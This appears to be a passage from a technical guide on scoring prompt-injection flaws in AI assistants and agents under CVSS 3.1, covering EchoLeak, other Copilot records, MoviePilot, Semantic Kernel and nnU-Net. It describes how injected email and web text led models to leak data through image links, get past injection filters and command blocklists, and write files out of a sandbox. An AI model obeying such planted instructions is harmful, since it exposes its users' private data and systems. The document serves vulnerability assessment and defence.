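In the first design, the assistant has the same access to mail as Mara. She can ask it to find any message in her mailbox or write to anyone. The assistant has no access rules of its own, and the mail server checks each request against Mara's permissions.

In the second design, the assistant handles only invoices. Rules in its program should restrict it to a folder called Invoices and let it reply only to the people who sent the invoices. However, the account it uses can open Mara's whole mailbox. The program checks the folder when the model lists messages, but a bug lets the model open any individual message without that check.

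A stranger sends an invoice with hidden instructions, and the assistant processes it automatically. Under either design, the stranger receives Mara's client letters in a message sent in her name.

| Step | Assistant with Mara's full access | Assistant restricted to invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What would a fix change? | The assistant's program, so that it asks before sending private mail | The assistant's program, so that it checks the folder every time |
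| 2. What grants its access? | The mail server, through Mara's permissions | The program's own folder rules |
| 3. What suffers harm, and who governs it? | Mara's letters, under the mail server | Mara's letters, under the mail server |
| 4. Was there a legitimate path? | Yes, Mara can use the assistant to read and send any of her mail | No, the assistant has no feature for reading mail outside Invoices |
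| Scope | Unchanged | Changed |
| Score | 8.2, High | 9.3, Critical |

If Mara has to ask for a summary before the attack works, the scores fall to 7.1 and 8.2, and neither is Critical.

The first result holds even if the assistant and mail server are in separate scopes. A scorer might say that the operating system on the assistant's computer governs the assistant, while the mail server is a separate authority. Step 4 would still give Unchanged because the assistant already gave Mara access to the letters.

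The second result depends on the program enforcing its folder rules, even imperfectly. If the only restriction were a sentence in the prompt telling the model to stay in Invoices, that sentence wouldn't count as a security authority. The program would let the model read the whole mailbox, and the scorer would have good reason to choose Unchanged.

The assistant with broad access therefore gets a lower score than the one whose developers tried to restrict it, even though the stranger obtains the same letters in both cases. This is because CVSS 3.1 raises the score when an attacker breaks out of a restriction, and the assistant with broad access has no restriction to break out of. A firm that compares the two scores could wrongly conclude that the unrestricted assistant is safer.

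A vendor may sell one product that customers can set up either way. FIRST tells scorers to assume the configuration the attack needs, if that configuration is reasonable. The vendor should therefore say which permission design the score assumes, especially if the same instructions would do less harm under another design.

Without that explanation, someone else may reject the Scope value. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/04/2025* (2025) shows that NVD changed Scope in one GitHub-issued score from Changed to Unchanged, with the comment "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." The change lowers the score from 10.0 to 9.8.

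Feng and colleagues propose a report format with a field for the affected component, the authority it runs under and what that authority governs. The format separates what the reporter claims from what the test showed, and lists facts that remain unknown. They recommend that a person check any High or Critical rating that depends on a Scope change.

For the invoice assistant, a short note beside the vector could read: "A fix would change the assistant's folder check. The program's rules restrict the assistant to the Invoices folder. The affected letters are elsewhere in the mailbox, under the mail server's authority, and the assistant has no feature for reading them, so Scope is Changed."

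## EchoLeak: one flaw scored 9.3 and 7.5

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail and files. An outsider could make Copilot leak some of that material by sending an employee one email. Microsoft, which issued the record (CVE-2025-32711), scored the flaw 9.3, and NVD scored it 7.5. Neither published a note explaining which security boundary, if any, the attack crossed, so the argument for each score has to be based on how the attack worked.

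### What the email did

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The CVE record followed on 11 June. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's prompt. Aim Labs wrote its email as if the instructions were for the human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. If the employee later asked about a related topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents. The model then followed the email's instruction to put the most sensitive information in its context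 into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and a Microsoft Teams service relayed the request, with the information in it, to the attacker's server.

Microsoft and NVD both rated the Confidentiality impact High. The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including earlier chat messages and the documents Copilot had just retrieved. That is less than the whole mailbox, but FIRST allows a High rating when an attacker gets only some restricted information, if disclosing it causes direct, serious harm.

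### Two metrics apart

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows both base vectors. Each describes a network attack of low complexity that needs no login or user action, with a High impact on Confidentiality and none on Availability. They differ only in Scope and Integrity. The 3.1 formulas give these results for the four possible combinations:

| Scope | Integrity | Before rounding up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
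| Unchanged | None (NVD's choice) | 7.482 | 7.5, High |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.104 | 8.2, High |
| Changed | None | 8.510 | 8.6, High |
| Changed | Low (Microsoft's choice) | 9.293 | 9.3, Critical |

Starting from NVD's vector, changing Scope alone adds 1.03 points before rounding, and setting Integrity to Low alone adds 0.62. Together they add 1.81, slightly more than their sum, because the formula for Scope Changed also increases the effect of Integrity. An assessor who accepts the Scope change but not the Integrity impact would score the flaw at only 8.6.

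Microsoft's full vector also includes three Temporal metrics, which show that no working attack code was known to be available, that an official fix existed and that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw. The first two multiply the base score by 0.91 and 0.95, and the third doesn't change it, which gives 8.1. By Microsoft's own values, the flaw was therefore High once the fix was in place, but people quote the base score of 9.3.

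### The case for each Scope value

Microsoft gave no public reason for rating Scope as Changed. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The rest of the advisory explains why customers don't need to do anything.

NVD gave only a generic reason. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2025* (2025), the comment beside EchoLeak's Scope is that a change is unclear and that NVD found no security boundary being crossed. The same comment appears beside all 12 records that Microsoft had marked as Changed, out of 40 in the report. NVD does accept some Scope changes, though. Its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) includes a different flaw that Microsoft had marked Unchanged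 and NVD raised to Changed, with the comment "Security boundary cross identified".

The comment on EchoLeak therefore probably means that NVD's analysts saw no boundary in the information they had, which may have been limited. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the record's references changed on 4 August, and GCVE gives the same date for the entry that links to Aim Labs' account. NVD had published its values almost a month earlier.

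The best argument for Changed is that the attack escaped controls built to contain it. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and a browser rule let its page load images only from approved domains. The attacker got information past both, which resembles the escape from Chrome's sandbox that FIRST marked as Changed. The affected mail and files were also in services that have their own access rules and don't exist just to serve Copilot.

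The comparison with a sandbox is weaker than it looks. The code that removed links was part of Copilot, so its failure was a bug inside the vulnerable component. The browser rule controlled where images could come from, not who could read an employee's mail. It also worked as written, since the image request went to an approved Microsoft domain. The browser and the Teams service carried the stolen information but suffered little harm themselves, unlike the browser in cross-site scripting.

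The argument for Unchanged is that a path to the data already existed. A fix would change Copilot, which reads mail and files with the employee's permissions, and the employee could already have asked it for any of the documents that leaked. As with Mara's assistant, a scorer can object that the outsider didn't have that path, but Unchanged is still the better-supported value. NVD chose Unchanged without making this argument.

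### Did the attacker alter anything?

NVD's comment on Integrity is "No integrity impacts identified". This is a fair reading of Microsoft's description, which mentions only disclosure. Ravia's account doesn't describe any change to a stored email or file either. Integrity was Low in the attack on Mara's assistant because the assistant sent a message in her name, which EchoLeak didn't do.

But the attacker did control part of Copilot's answer. The email could make Copilot add an image and omit the email from its cited sources, which would mislead the employee about where the answer came from. These changes seem to fit FIRST's definition of Low, which covers limited changes that do no direct, serious harm. Microsoft may have reasoned similarly, though it hasn't explained its choice.

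The demonstrated attack doesn't support Ravia's broader claim of a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity", which would suggest High. An email that made Copilot give the employee false payment details, for example, would be a stronger case for High.

For a scorer who has read Aim Labs' account, Low is a slightly better Integrity rating than None, because the missing citation misled the employee and wasn't needed for the leak. The image alone would support None, since it was only a means of getting data out and the disclosure already counts under Confidentiality. With Scope Unchanged, rating Integrity Low gives a score of 8.2.

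### Zero-click and User Interaction

Aim Labs called EchoLeak a zero-click flaw because the employee didn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. But the email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it, which Copilot did in response to a question in the attack Aim Labs described. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists that question as a step in the attack, between the arrival of the email and the leak.

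Microsoft and NVD both set User Interaction to None, so NVD's report has no comment on it. There is a reasonable case for None, because people who have Copilot ask it questions all day without the attacker persuading them to. Aim Labs also wrote its email to match many everyday subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding, so that the attack didn't depend on the user asking a particular question. CISA marked the flaw as one that attackers could automate.

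However, FIRST's wording favours Required because it makes no exception for normal behaviour. When FIRST scored the malicious script in Cantemo Portal, it counted opening a page as user interaction even though the victim was using the site as intended, much as someone does when asking Copilot a question.

Changing User Interaction to Required lowers Exploitability to 2.835, so Microsoft's vector scores 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835), or about 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2. NVD's vector falls to 6.5. Of the two mixed vectors, the one with only Scope Changed falls from 8.6 to 7.4, and the one with only Integrity Low falls from 8.2 to 7.1. None of the four is then Critical. Microsoft's rating therefore depended on User Interaction as much as on Scope, although User Interaction isn't part of the published disagreement. Choosing the better-supported value for each of the three metrics (Scope Unchanged,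 Integrity Low and User Interaction Required) gives 7.1, which is lower than either published score.

Scoring User Interaction as Required can hide a difference between attacks, because CVSS 3.1 has only two values for this metric. Aim Labs first built two versions of the attack, one in which the employee had to click a link in Copilot's answer and one in which they had to accept an invitation to the attacker's website. Both clearly need user interaction, and both are harder to pull off than the final version, which only needs the employee to ask Copilot an ordinary question. If the final version is also scored as Required, all three can get the same score, and the vector doesn't show that Aim Labs removed the click.

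### Microsoft's other Copilot records

Microsoft has published several other records for information leaks from Copilot products. Those in the table, shown with Microsoft's values, are all network attacks of low complexity that need no login and don't affect Availability.

| Record | Product and date | User Interaction | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | None | Changed | High | Low | 9.3 |
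| CVE-2025-53787 | Copilot Business Chat, August 2025 | None | Unchanged | High | Low | 8.2 |
| CVE-2025-53774 | Copilot Business Chat, August 2025 | None | Unchanged | Low | Low | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-59252 | Word Copilot, October 2025 | None | Changed | High | Low | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-21520 | Copilot Studio, January 2026 | None | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-26129 | Copilot Business Chat, May 2026 | None | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |
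| CVE-2026-26164 | Copilot Business Chat, May 2026 | None | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026 | Required | Unchanged | High | None | 6.5 |

CVE-2025-53787 is the closest comparison, because its vector differs from EchoLeak's only in Scope. But the public description in OpenCVE's *Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) only repeats the title. The other August flaw has the same title and description in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), yet Microsoft rated its Confidentiality impact as Low. Readers can't tell from these descriptions why Microsoft rated one leak as more serious than the other, or why neither changed Scope.

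Some websites give 7.5 for both August flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787*, for example, shows a vector with Integrity None above a field that lists Integrity as Low. Its temporal score is 7.1, which fits a base score of 8.2 and not 7.5, because the temporal multipliers of 0.91 and 0.95 would reduce 7.5 to 6.5. The page has evidently combined values from two sources. The 8.2 is Microsoft's, and the 7.5 is probably NVD's.

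In October 2025, Microsoft went back to setting Scope to Changed. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows a flaw in Word Copilot with the same base vector as EchoLeak. NVD didn't add a score, so the record has only Microsoft's 9.3. CISA judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak but not this attack, though Microsoft set User Interaction to None for both. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) shows a second October flaw with the same description and a score of 9.3, which isn't possible in CVSS 3.1 with Scope Unchanged.

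All four 2026 records in the table have Scope Unchanged and Integrity None. One is for a flaw in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. According to ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities*, Capsule Security found that text entered in a SharePoint form could make an agent leak data. This looks a lot like EchoLeak, with a form in place of an email, but STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Scope as Unchanged. Its description mentions only the exposure of sensitive information, not a form or a prompt.

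The two Business Chat flaws from May are harder to compare because Microsoft did not explain how either attack worked. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to a failure to neutralise special elements in input. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) uses the broad injection class CWE-74, to which Microsoft had moved EchoLeak three months earlier. CVE-2026-26164 and EchoLeak have different Scope values, and the class can't explain the difference because they share it.

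The last record in the table is for SearchLeak, which researchers at Varonis found. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could expose emails, calendar details and files. The link carried the attacker's text into Copilot. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives a score of 6.5, although Microsoft also rated the flaw Critical on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS. NVD scored it 7.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows a 7.5 vector with User Interaction None, which is hard to defend for an attack that needs a click.

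SearchLeak and EchoLeak exposed similar material from the same product, but Microsoft's scores for them are 2.8 points apart. Their vectors differ in three metrics. Starting from EchoLeak's 9.3, requiring user interaction lowers the score to 8.2, changing Scope to Unchanged lowers it to 7.1, and removing the Integrity impact lowers it to SearchLeak's 6.5. The click that SearchLeak requires explains at most the user interaction change. The public accounts give no clear reason for the Scope change, since both attacks made Copilot misuse the victim's access to mail and files.

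Microsoft's descriptions don't explain the different Scope ratings. Apart from the product's name, the sentence describing SearchLeak is identical to the one describing the Word Copilot flaw, which scored 9.3 with Scope Changed. There may be technical differences that Microsoft hasn't disclosed, or different analysts may have read the definition of Scope differently. Microsoft may also have changed its approach after October 2025, but that wouldn't explain why it had already chosen Scope Unchanged in August.

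## Scoring hijacked tools

EchoLeak made an assistant disclose information, but other injections make an agent take actions such as running a command, changing a repository or sending a request to another service. Both the harm and the Scope metric then depend on the tool that carries out the action.

### What a scorer needs to know about the tool

A tool's scope depends partly on whether it is part of the agent's product. If the agent's developers supply a tool that works only for that agent, it is in the agent's scope even if it has its own access rules. A tool that another company runs for many customers is usually in a different scope, which is probably why VulnCheck marked the Context7 flaw as Changed.

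If the tool runs inside a sandbox, Scope is Unchanged when the harm stays in the sandbox and Changed when it reaches the host computer.

The Scope score depends partly on the tool's credentials, which determine what the tool could already do. A tool that acts with the user's permissions gives the attacker access the user already had, which favours scoring Scope as Unchanged. Some tools have their own credentials that allow more than the agent should be able to do. An injection that exploits this extra access is a better candidate for Changed.

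Finally, the scorer should compare the action with the tool's intended reach. A tool built to run any command is meant to reach the whole computer, so an attacker who runs a command through it stays within that reach. But if a bug lets an attacker write elsewhere through a tool built to save reports in one folder, the action exceeds the tool's intended reach.

The table shows five published v3.1 records, all for network attacks of low complexity. The last column gives the score with the opposite Scope value.

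| Flaw | What the injected text could do | Login needed | User action | Impact (C, I, A) | Published Scope and score | With the other Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | Run commands on the host | None | Required | High, High, High | Unchanged, 8.8 | 9.6 |
| MCP Calculate Server, CVE-2026-44717 | Run code on the server | None | None | High, High, High | Unchanged, 9.8 | 10.0 |
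| nnU-Net, CVE-2026-44246 | Steer an agent that handles GitHub issues | None | None | Low, Low, None | Changed, 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Semantic Kernel file write, CVE-2026-25592 | Copy a file from a sandbox to the host | Low | None | High, High, High | Changed, 10 (the vector gives 9.9) | 8.8 |
| Semantic Kernel filter, CVE-2026-26030 | Run code on the agent's host | Low | None | High, High, High | Changed, 10 (the vector gives 9.9) | 8.8 |

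### Commands on the agent's own computer

MoviePilot's agent has a tool that runs operating system commands, and an attacker can lead the agent to use it through text on a web page or in a torrent description. The program checks each command against a list of forbidden ones, but according to GCVE, the attacker can instruct the model in that text to set an option that confirms a dangerous command and bypasses the check. The agent works in an administrator's session, so the command then runs on the host.

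VulnCheck's choice of Unchanged is well supported because MoviePilot supplies the command tool, which already lets an administrator run commands on the host. The best argument for Changed is that the attacker starts with text on a web page and ends up controlling the host, and MoviePilot may be a security authority separate from the host's operating system because it distinguishes administrators from other users.

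The list of forbidden commands doesn't change this, because it is a filter inside the vulnerable component, and a forbidden command that gets past it runs with the same operating system permissions as an allowed one.

Without a sandbox, the operating system governs both the agent and whatever the command reaches, so Scope is usually Unchanged for command execution on an agent's own host. The High ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability already account for the attacker's control of the machine. FIRST scored Shellshock, a flaw in ordinary software, the same way.

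GitHub, which issued the vulnerability record, scored a flaw in MCP Calculate Server 9.8 (Critical) without a Scope change. The server does mathematics for agents. Before version 0.1.1, it evaluated each expression with a Python function that runs text as code, so an attacker could send code instead of a calculation. A Scope change would have raised the score by only 0.2, to the maximum of 10.

MoviePilot's vector differs from the calculator's only in the User Interaction metric. VulnCheck set MoviePilot's to Required, presumably because someone has to give its agent a task that leads it to the malicious content. GitHub set the calculator's to None, which is right if an attacker can send expressions straight to the server. But GitHub titled the record "Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution), which suggests that the expression arrives through an agent. If a user has to give that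 agent a task, the calculator's score also falls to 8.8.

### Semantic Kernel and its sandbox

In May, Microsoft (2026) described how its researchers had used two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents, to turn prompt injection into code execution. GitHub had issued the records for both flaws in February and marked Scope as Changed in each. The case for Changed is much stronger for one flaw than for the other.

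The file-write flaw was in a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in an isolated cloud sandbox. Helper functions on the host copy files in and out of the sandbox. The developers had accidentally exposed the download helper to the model as a tool, and the helper didn't restrict where on the host it saved files. Injected instructions could therefore make the agent create a program in the sandbox and save it in the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time a user signed in.

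Changed is the right value for Scope here. The sandbox existed to keep code away from the host, and Microsoft explains that the plugin's security relied entirely on that boundary. In a sandbox escape, FIRST expects the flaw to be in the component that controls the boundary, and the helper controlled what crossed it. This answers a scorer who objects that the helper ran on the host, so the operating system governed both the helper and the files it wrote. There was also no legitimate path across the boundary, because the developers had never meant the model to call the helper. Their fix stopped the model from calling it and added a check on where it could save files.

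MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) lists a score of 10, but its vector gives 9.9 because Privileges Required is Low. None is reasonable if a stranger can place the injected text on a page the agent reads, and it would raise the score to 10.0. But the demonstrated attack needed a user to sign in before the program ran. Counting that as user interaction gives 9.0 with Privileges Required Low and 9.6 with None. All of these scores are Critical. With Scope Unchanged, the flaw would be Critical (9.8) only if it needed neither a login nor a user action.

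The filter flaw was in a part of Semantic Kernel that searches stored data. Microsoft demonstrated it by building an agent that finds hotels. The framework inserted the city name supplied by the model into a line of Python code and ran that line. A single crafted prompt made the model supply code instead of a city name, and that code started a program on the computer running the agent.

In its March advisory on this flaw, Microsoft (2026) explains why Scope is Changed only by repeating FIRST's definition, without naming the impacted component or either security authority. Microsoft also says that the attacker's code would run "with the application's permissions". This suggests that Scope is Unchanged, because FIRST puts a library in the scope of the program that embeds it, and the attacker gains only what that program could already do.

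Unchanged is the better-supported value for Scope, and it lowers the score to 8.8. A better argument for Changed, which Microsoft doesn't make in the advisory, is that the framework ran the filter in a sandbox. A scorer could call it that because the framework first checked the filter for dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. But the code still ran inside the application, without a separate, smaller set of permissions. Like MoviePilot's list of forbidden commands, these restrictions were part of the vulnerable component.

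The advisory also contradicts itself about Privileges Required, which may have lowered the score. Microsoft set the metric to Low and explains that any authenticated attacker could exploit the flaw, but in another answer it says the attacker wouldn't need to sign in. If so, Privileges Required should be None, and correcting it along with changing Scope to Unchanged lowers the score only from 9.9 to 9.8. Correcting Scope alone takes the flaw out of the Critical band. Anyone who challenges a Scope value should therefore check the rest of the vector too.

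GCVE (2026) shows that GitHub also listed this flaw as 10, and that NVD displays 9.9 for the same vector. NVD didn't add its own assessment. Microsoft rated the flaw only Important on its own severity scale.

A customer can't tell from either Semantic Kernel score how severe the flaw is in a particular product. FIRST tells people scoring a library to assume a reasonable worst case, including high privileges, and to state their assumptions where possible. The maker of a product that uses the library should then calculate a new score, which is 0 if the product never uses the faulty function.

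A product that runs its whole agent inside a sandbox may also get a different score. The next table covers a hypothetical agent that reads a malicious page at a user's request and then runs the attacker's command.

| Where the command does harm | Scope | Impact (C, I, A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the host, with no sandbox | Unchanged | High, High, High | 8.8 |
| In a sandbox that contains only temporary files | Unchanged | None, Low, Low | 5.4 |
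| On the host, after an escape from the sandbox | Changed | High, High, High | 9.6 |

A working sandbox lowers the score by limiting the damage. If the sandbox contains the user's private documents, Confidentiality may still be High. The third row usually involves a separate flaw in the mechanism that enforces the boundary.

Some products have a sandbox on one operating system and not on another. FIRST allows the vendor to publish a score for each platform, with an explanation of which score applies to which platform. A vendor that publishes only one score must use the highest.

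### Changes to a repository and requests to local services

The nnU-Net project, which develops image-analysis software, used an agent to sort issues opened on its GitHub page. A workflow, a set of automated steps run by GitHub, put each new issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, so an issue could contain instructions for the agent. NIST's *CVE-2026-44246 Detail* describes the agent as able to run commands, with permission to comment on the current issue and change its labels.

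GitHub marked Scope as Changed, but Unchanged is better supported. The project had built the agent to comment on issues and label them, using permissions the project had given it, so the agent's path to the issues already existed. GitHub probably chose Changed because the flaw was in the project's workflow and the harm was to issues under GitHub's own access rules, which do look like separate authorities. With Scope Unchanged, the score falls from 7.2 to 6.5, which is Medium.

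The description gives some support for scoring Scope as Changed because it also mentions steering the agent beyond its intended purpose. If the attacker's commands could reach files or credentials that the agent had no reason to use, Scope might be Changed and the impact would probably be higher than Low. But the only specific harm in the description is to actions on issues.

Two other values in the nnU-Net vector are open to question. Privileges Required is None, although the attacker must be logged in to GitHub. Anyone can open an account, which may explain the choice, but Low is the more literal reading of a metric about prior access. Confidentiality is Low, yet the description doesn't identify any information that the attacker would obtain. With Scope Unchanged, changing only Privileges Required to Low gives a score of 5.4, changing only Confidentiality to None gives 5.3, and making both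 changes gives 4.3. The published score is 2.9 points higher than 4.3, and Scope accounts for only 0.7 of that difference.

An agent can also carry an attack to another service on its own computer. In June, Microsoft (2026) described such a case in AutoGen Studio, a program for building agents. A web page could use a browsing agent to reach a privileged service meant only for programs on the same machine. Microsoft fixed the problem during development, and the affected feature was never released on the Python Package Index.

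When an attacker uses a hijacked tool to reach a local service, Scope depends on what protects that service. If the service has its own access rules and no feature lets the agent's users reach it, an attack that gets past those rules supports a score of Changed. If the service accepts any request from the same computer and relies on the operating system for protection, there may be no second security authority, so Unchanged is more likely, even if the attacker can run code on the machine.

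### Attack Vector for content from a network

Attack Vector and Attack Complexity can affect these scores as much as Scope does. The table changes one metric at a time in each published vector.

| Flaw | Published vector | Attack Vector Local | Attack Complexity High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoviePilot | 8.8 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| MCP Calculate Server | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| nnU-Net | 7.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Semantic Kernel, either flaw | 9.9 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

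Injected text often travels over a network, but that alone doesn't make the Attack Vector Network. A flaw in an office program that opens a downloaded document is Local, but FIRST chooses Network if the flaw is in the component that receives the malicious data, such as the browser or one of its extensions.

Network is the right Attack Vector value for MoviePilot because its own tools fetch the malicious page, as in the browser example. This holds even though the browsing tool receives the text and passes it to the model, a separate component, because both work inside the product that needs the fix, much as an extension works inside a browser. The same reasoning applies to nnU-Net's workflow, which takes text directly from GitHub issues.

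Coding agents are harder to score. Eclipse Theia, a platform for programming tools, had two flaws that let a malicious repository give instructions to its AI agent. In one, the instructions were in template files that Theia loaded automatically, and in the other, they were in file and folder names. According to GCVE, the Eclipse Foundation set the Attack Vector to Local for both. The foundation published only v4.0 scores, but a similar v3.1 vector with three High impacts and required user interaction would score 7.8.

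An Attack Vector of Local makes sense if a developer downloads the repository and then opens it in Theia, as in FIRST's office document example. If a coding agent fetches the repository itself, Network is the better value, and the score rises by a full point to 8.8 even if the agent follows the same malicious file.

Another FIRST rule complicates scoring for attacks that steal data, because it sets Attack Vector to Network if an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even when it starts locally. FIRST's example is a local program that an attacker tricks into sending sensitive data to a remote server. One of the attacks on Theia leaked data by making the program load an image, which would need a connection. Scored alone under v3.1, with Confidentiality High and no other impact, it would get 6.5. The attack that runs commands would score higher, at 7.8, despite its Local value.

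For MCP Calculate Server, the right Attack Vector value depends on how expressions reach it. Network is correct if the server accepts them over a network. But an agent can also start an MCP server as a program on the same computer and pass it text directly, which suggests Local and a score of 8.4. If a user also has to give the agent a task, the score falls to 7.8. In its description of the flaw, GitHub doesn't state which arrangement it assumed.

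### Attack Complexity when an injection sometimes fails

FIRST asks whether the attacker can exploit the flaw "at will". A malicious expression sent straight to the calculator meets that criterion because the same input has the same effect every time. An injected instruction may not meet it, since it works only if the model follows it. The general description of prompt injection on GCVE warns that models don't respond consistently and recommends repeating each test several times.

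Scorers mostly choose Low anyway, as they did for all five records in the table of published scores. Amazon, however, chose High for a flaw in its Strands Agents Tools and scored it 8.1. None of these records includes a success rate, so readers can't tell whether the scorers measured one.

The usual argument for rating Attack Complexity Low is that an attacker can easily retry. If an injection works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, someone who opens twenty GitHub issues has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one will work.

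However, one of FIRST's examples of High complexity is an attacker who has to repeat an attack to win a race condition, a flaw that can be exploited only when two operations happen in a certain order. Those retries may also take little effort. FIRST requires only that the attacker need some effort for High, not a particular amount. High is therefore the better-supported value for an injection that usually fails, though Low still suits one that works in most attempts.

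CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity* shows a three-level scale from before CVSS version 3, on which Medium meant that the conditions for access were "somewhat specialized". Medium would suit an injection that works perhaps a third of the time. Version 3.1 allows only Low or High, and the choice can change the score by more than a point.

FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the target's weaknesses and default defences, so a defence that sometimes stops an attack doesn't automatically make Attack Complexity High. MoviePilot's check on dangerous commands adds little difficulty if the attacker's text can always include the option that gets past it. If a customer adds a separate filter for injected text, its effect belongs in that customer's Environmental score.

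The model's reliability also doesn't matter if the attacker can bypass the model. In its advisory on the Semantic Kernel filter, Microsoft describes an application that lets users submit filter text directly, without going through a model, so Low is correct for that application. In the hotel demonstration, the model had to pass the attacker's code to the search tool, so a scorer would need to test how often it did.

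A base score should last, but such a test result may not, because a vendor can replace the model and make an injection much more or less reliable without changing the flawed code. A scorer who sets Attack Complexity by testing should therefore record the model's version, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded, such as 14 of 20. The next reviewer can then check the result and repeat the test if the model has changed.

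## Scoring leaks and actions that cross between users

Some prompt injection findings harm another user of the same application. For example, an employee's question may return a colleague's private file, or an agent may act in the colleague's name. Under CVSS 3.1, Scope changes only if the harm reaches a component under a different security authority. Two accounts in one application usually share an authority, so harm to another user doesn't usually change Scope, though people who report such findings sometimes argue that it's enough.

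### Users and components

FIRST's statement that users aren't components comes from an example about a crashed server, so it doesn't directly cover leaked data. But the glossary in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) supports the same conclusion. It limits components to hardware and software and defines a scope as "the collection of privileges defined and managed by an authorization authority". If one mechanism manages two employees' privileges, an attacker who gets from one employee's account to the other's stays in the same scope, even if the privileges differ.

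The harm to the other user still counts, but under Confidentiality and Integrity. In *Beyond CVSS*, an article for Intigriti, Barlow (2026) describes a customer service chatbot with a tool that looks up orders in a shop's back office. A prompt injection makes the chatbot call the tool without proper authorisation and return another customer's order. Barlow argues that CVSS can score this like any other security flaw because it affects confidentiality.

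Barlow doesn't give a vector, but one is easy to work out. If the attacker needs an ordinary customer login and nobody else has to act, the score is 4.3 with Confidentiality Low and 6.5 with Confidentiality High. Confidentiality might be Low if the order is for printer paper and High if it reveals a medical condition. If the chatbot answers people who haven't logged in, the scores rise to 5.3 and 7.5.

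All four scores assume Scope is Unchanged. The chatbot already has a feature that lets customers look up orders in the back office. This resembles FIRST's example of an application that gives users restricted access to shared resources, which FIRST marks as Unchanged. A scorer might object that the back office has its own authority because it also serves the warehouse and the accounts department. Changed would be easier to defend if the injection reached staff payroll records, which none of the chatbot's features lets customers see.

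Some harm to users has no CVSS score. Barlow points out that a chatbot that produces hateful language hasn't affected confidentiality, integrity or availability, however much the language upsets the reader or embarrasses the company.

The number of victims may not affect the base score either. If Confidentiality is already High when one customer's order leaks, it can't go higher when a hundred thousand do. The shop can use the Environmental metrics to record that confidentiality is especially important for this system, which multiplies the Confidentiality weight by 1.5 and raises the score from 6.5 to 8.3. FIRST bases this adjustment mainly on the type of data, though the volume may also influence it. Scorers may be tempted to account for the number of victims by changing Scope instead, but that would raise the score only to 7.7.

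### A shared index without a permission filter

Suppose Mara's firm gives all its employees the same assistant. The assistant's program retrieves passages from a search index of the firm's documents. It should discard any that the person asking has no right to read, but the developers forgot to add this check.

Mara asks how salary reviews work. The program finds a passage from the partners' private pay file and adds it to the prompt, and the model summarises it for her. This is an ordinary access control failure in the program around the model. No one injected any instructions, and the model worked as intended.

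A fix would add the missing filter to the assistant's program. If the index is part of the assistant, the leaked passage was under the same authority as the assistant, so Scope is Unchanged. If the leak requires an ordinary login but no action by another user, and Confidentiality is High, the score is 6.5.

The firm copied the pay file into the index, and the assistant then became responsible for protecting the copy. The best argument for Changed is that the original is on a file server whose own access rules stop Mara from opening it, but those rules didn't fail.

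The argument for Changed is stronger if the assistant has no index and searches the file server directly, using an account that can read everything, because there are then two authorities. Unchanged is still the better-supported value, because searching the file server is one of the assistant's features and Mara has abused it to read more than she is allowed to. If the program's rules were supposed to keep the assistant out of the partners' folder, the case would resemble that of the invoice assistant that could read the rest of Mara's mailbox, and Changed would be better.

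A stranger could combine the missing filter with prompt injection by emailing instructions for Mara's assistant to find the pay file and send it to an outside address. If the assistant processes mail automatically, the combined attack scores 8.2 with Scope Unchanged, the same as the earlier theft of her client letters. The score doesn't rise, even though the stranger gets documents that Mara herself couldn't open, because Confidentiality was already High.

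### Customers with separate access control

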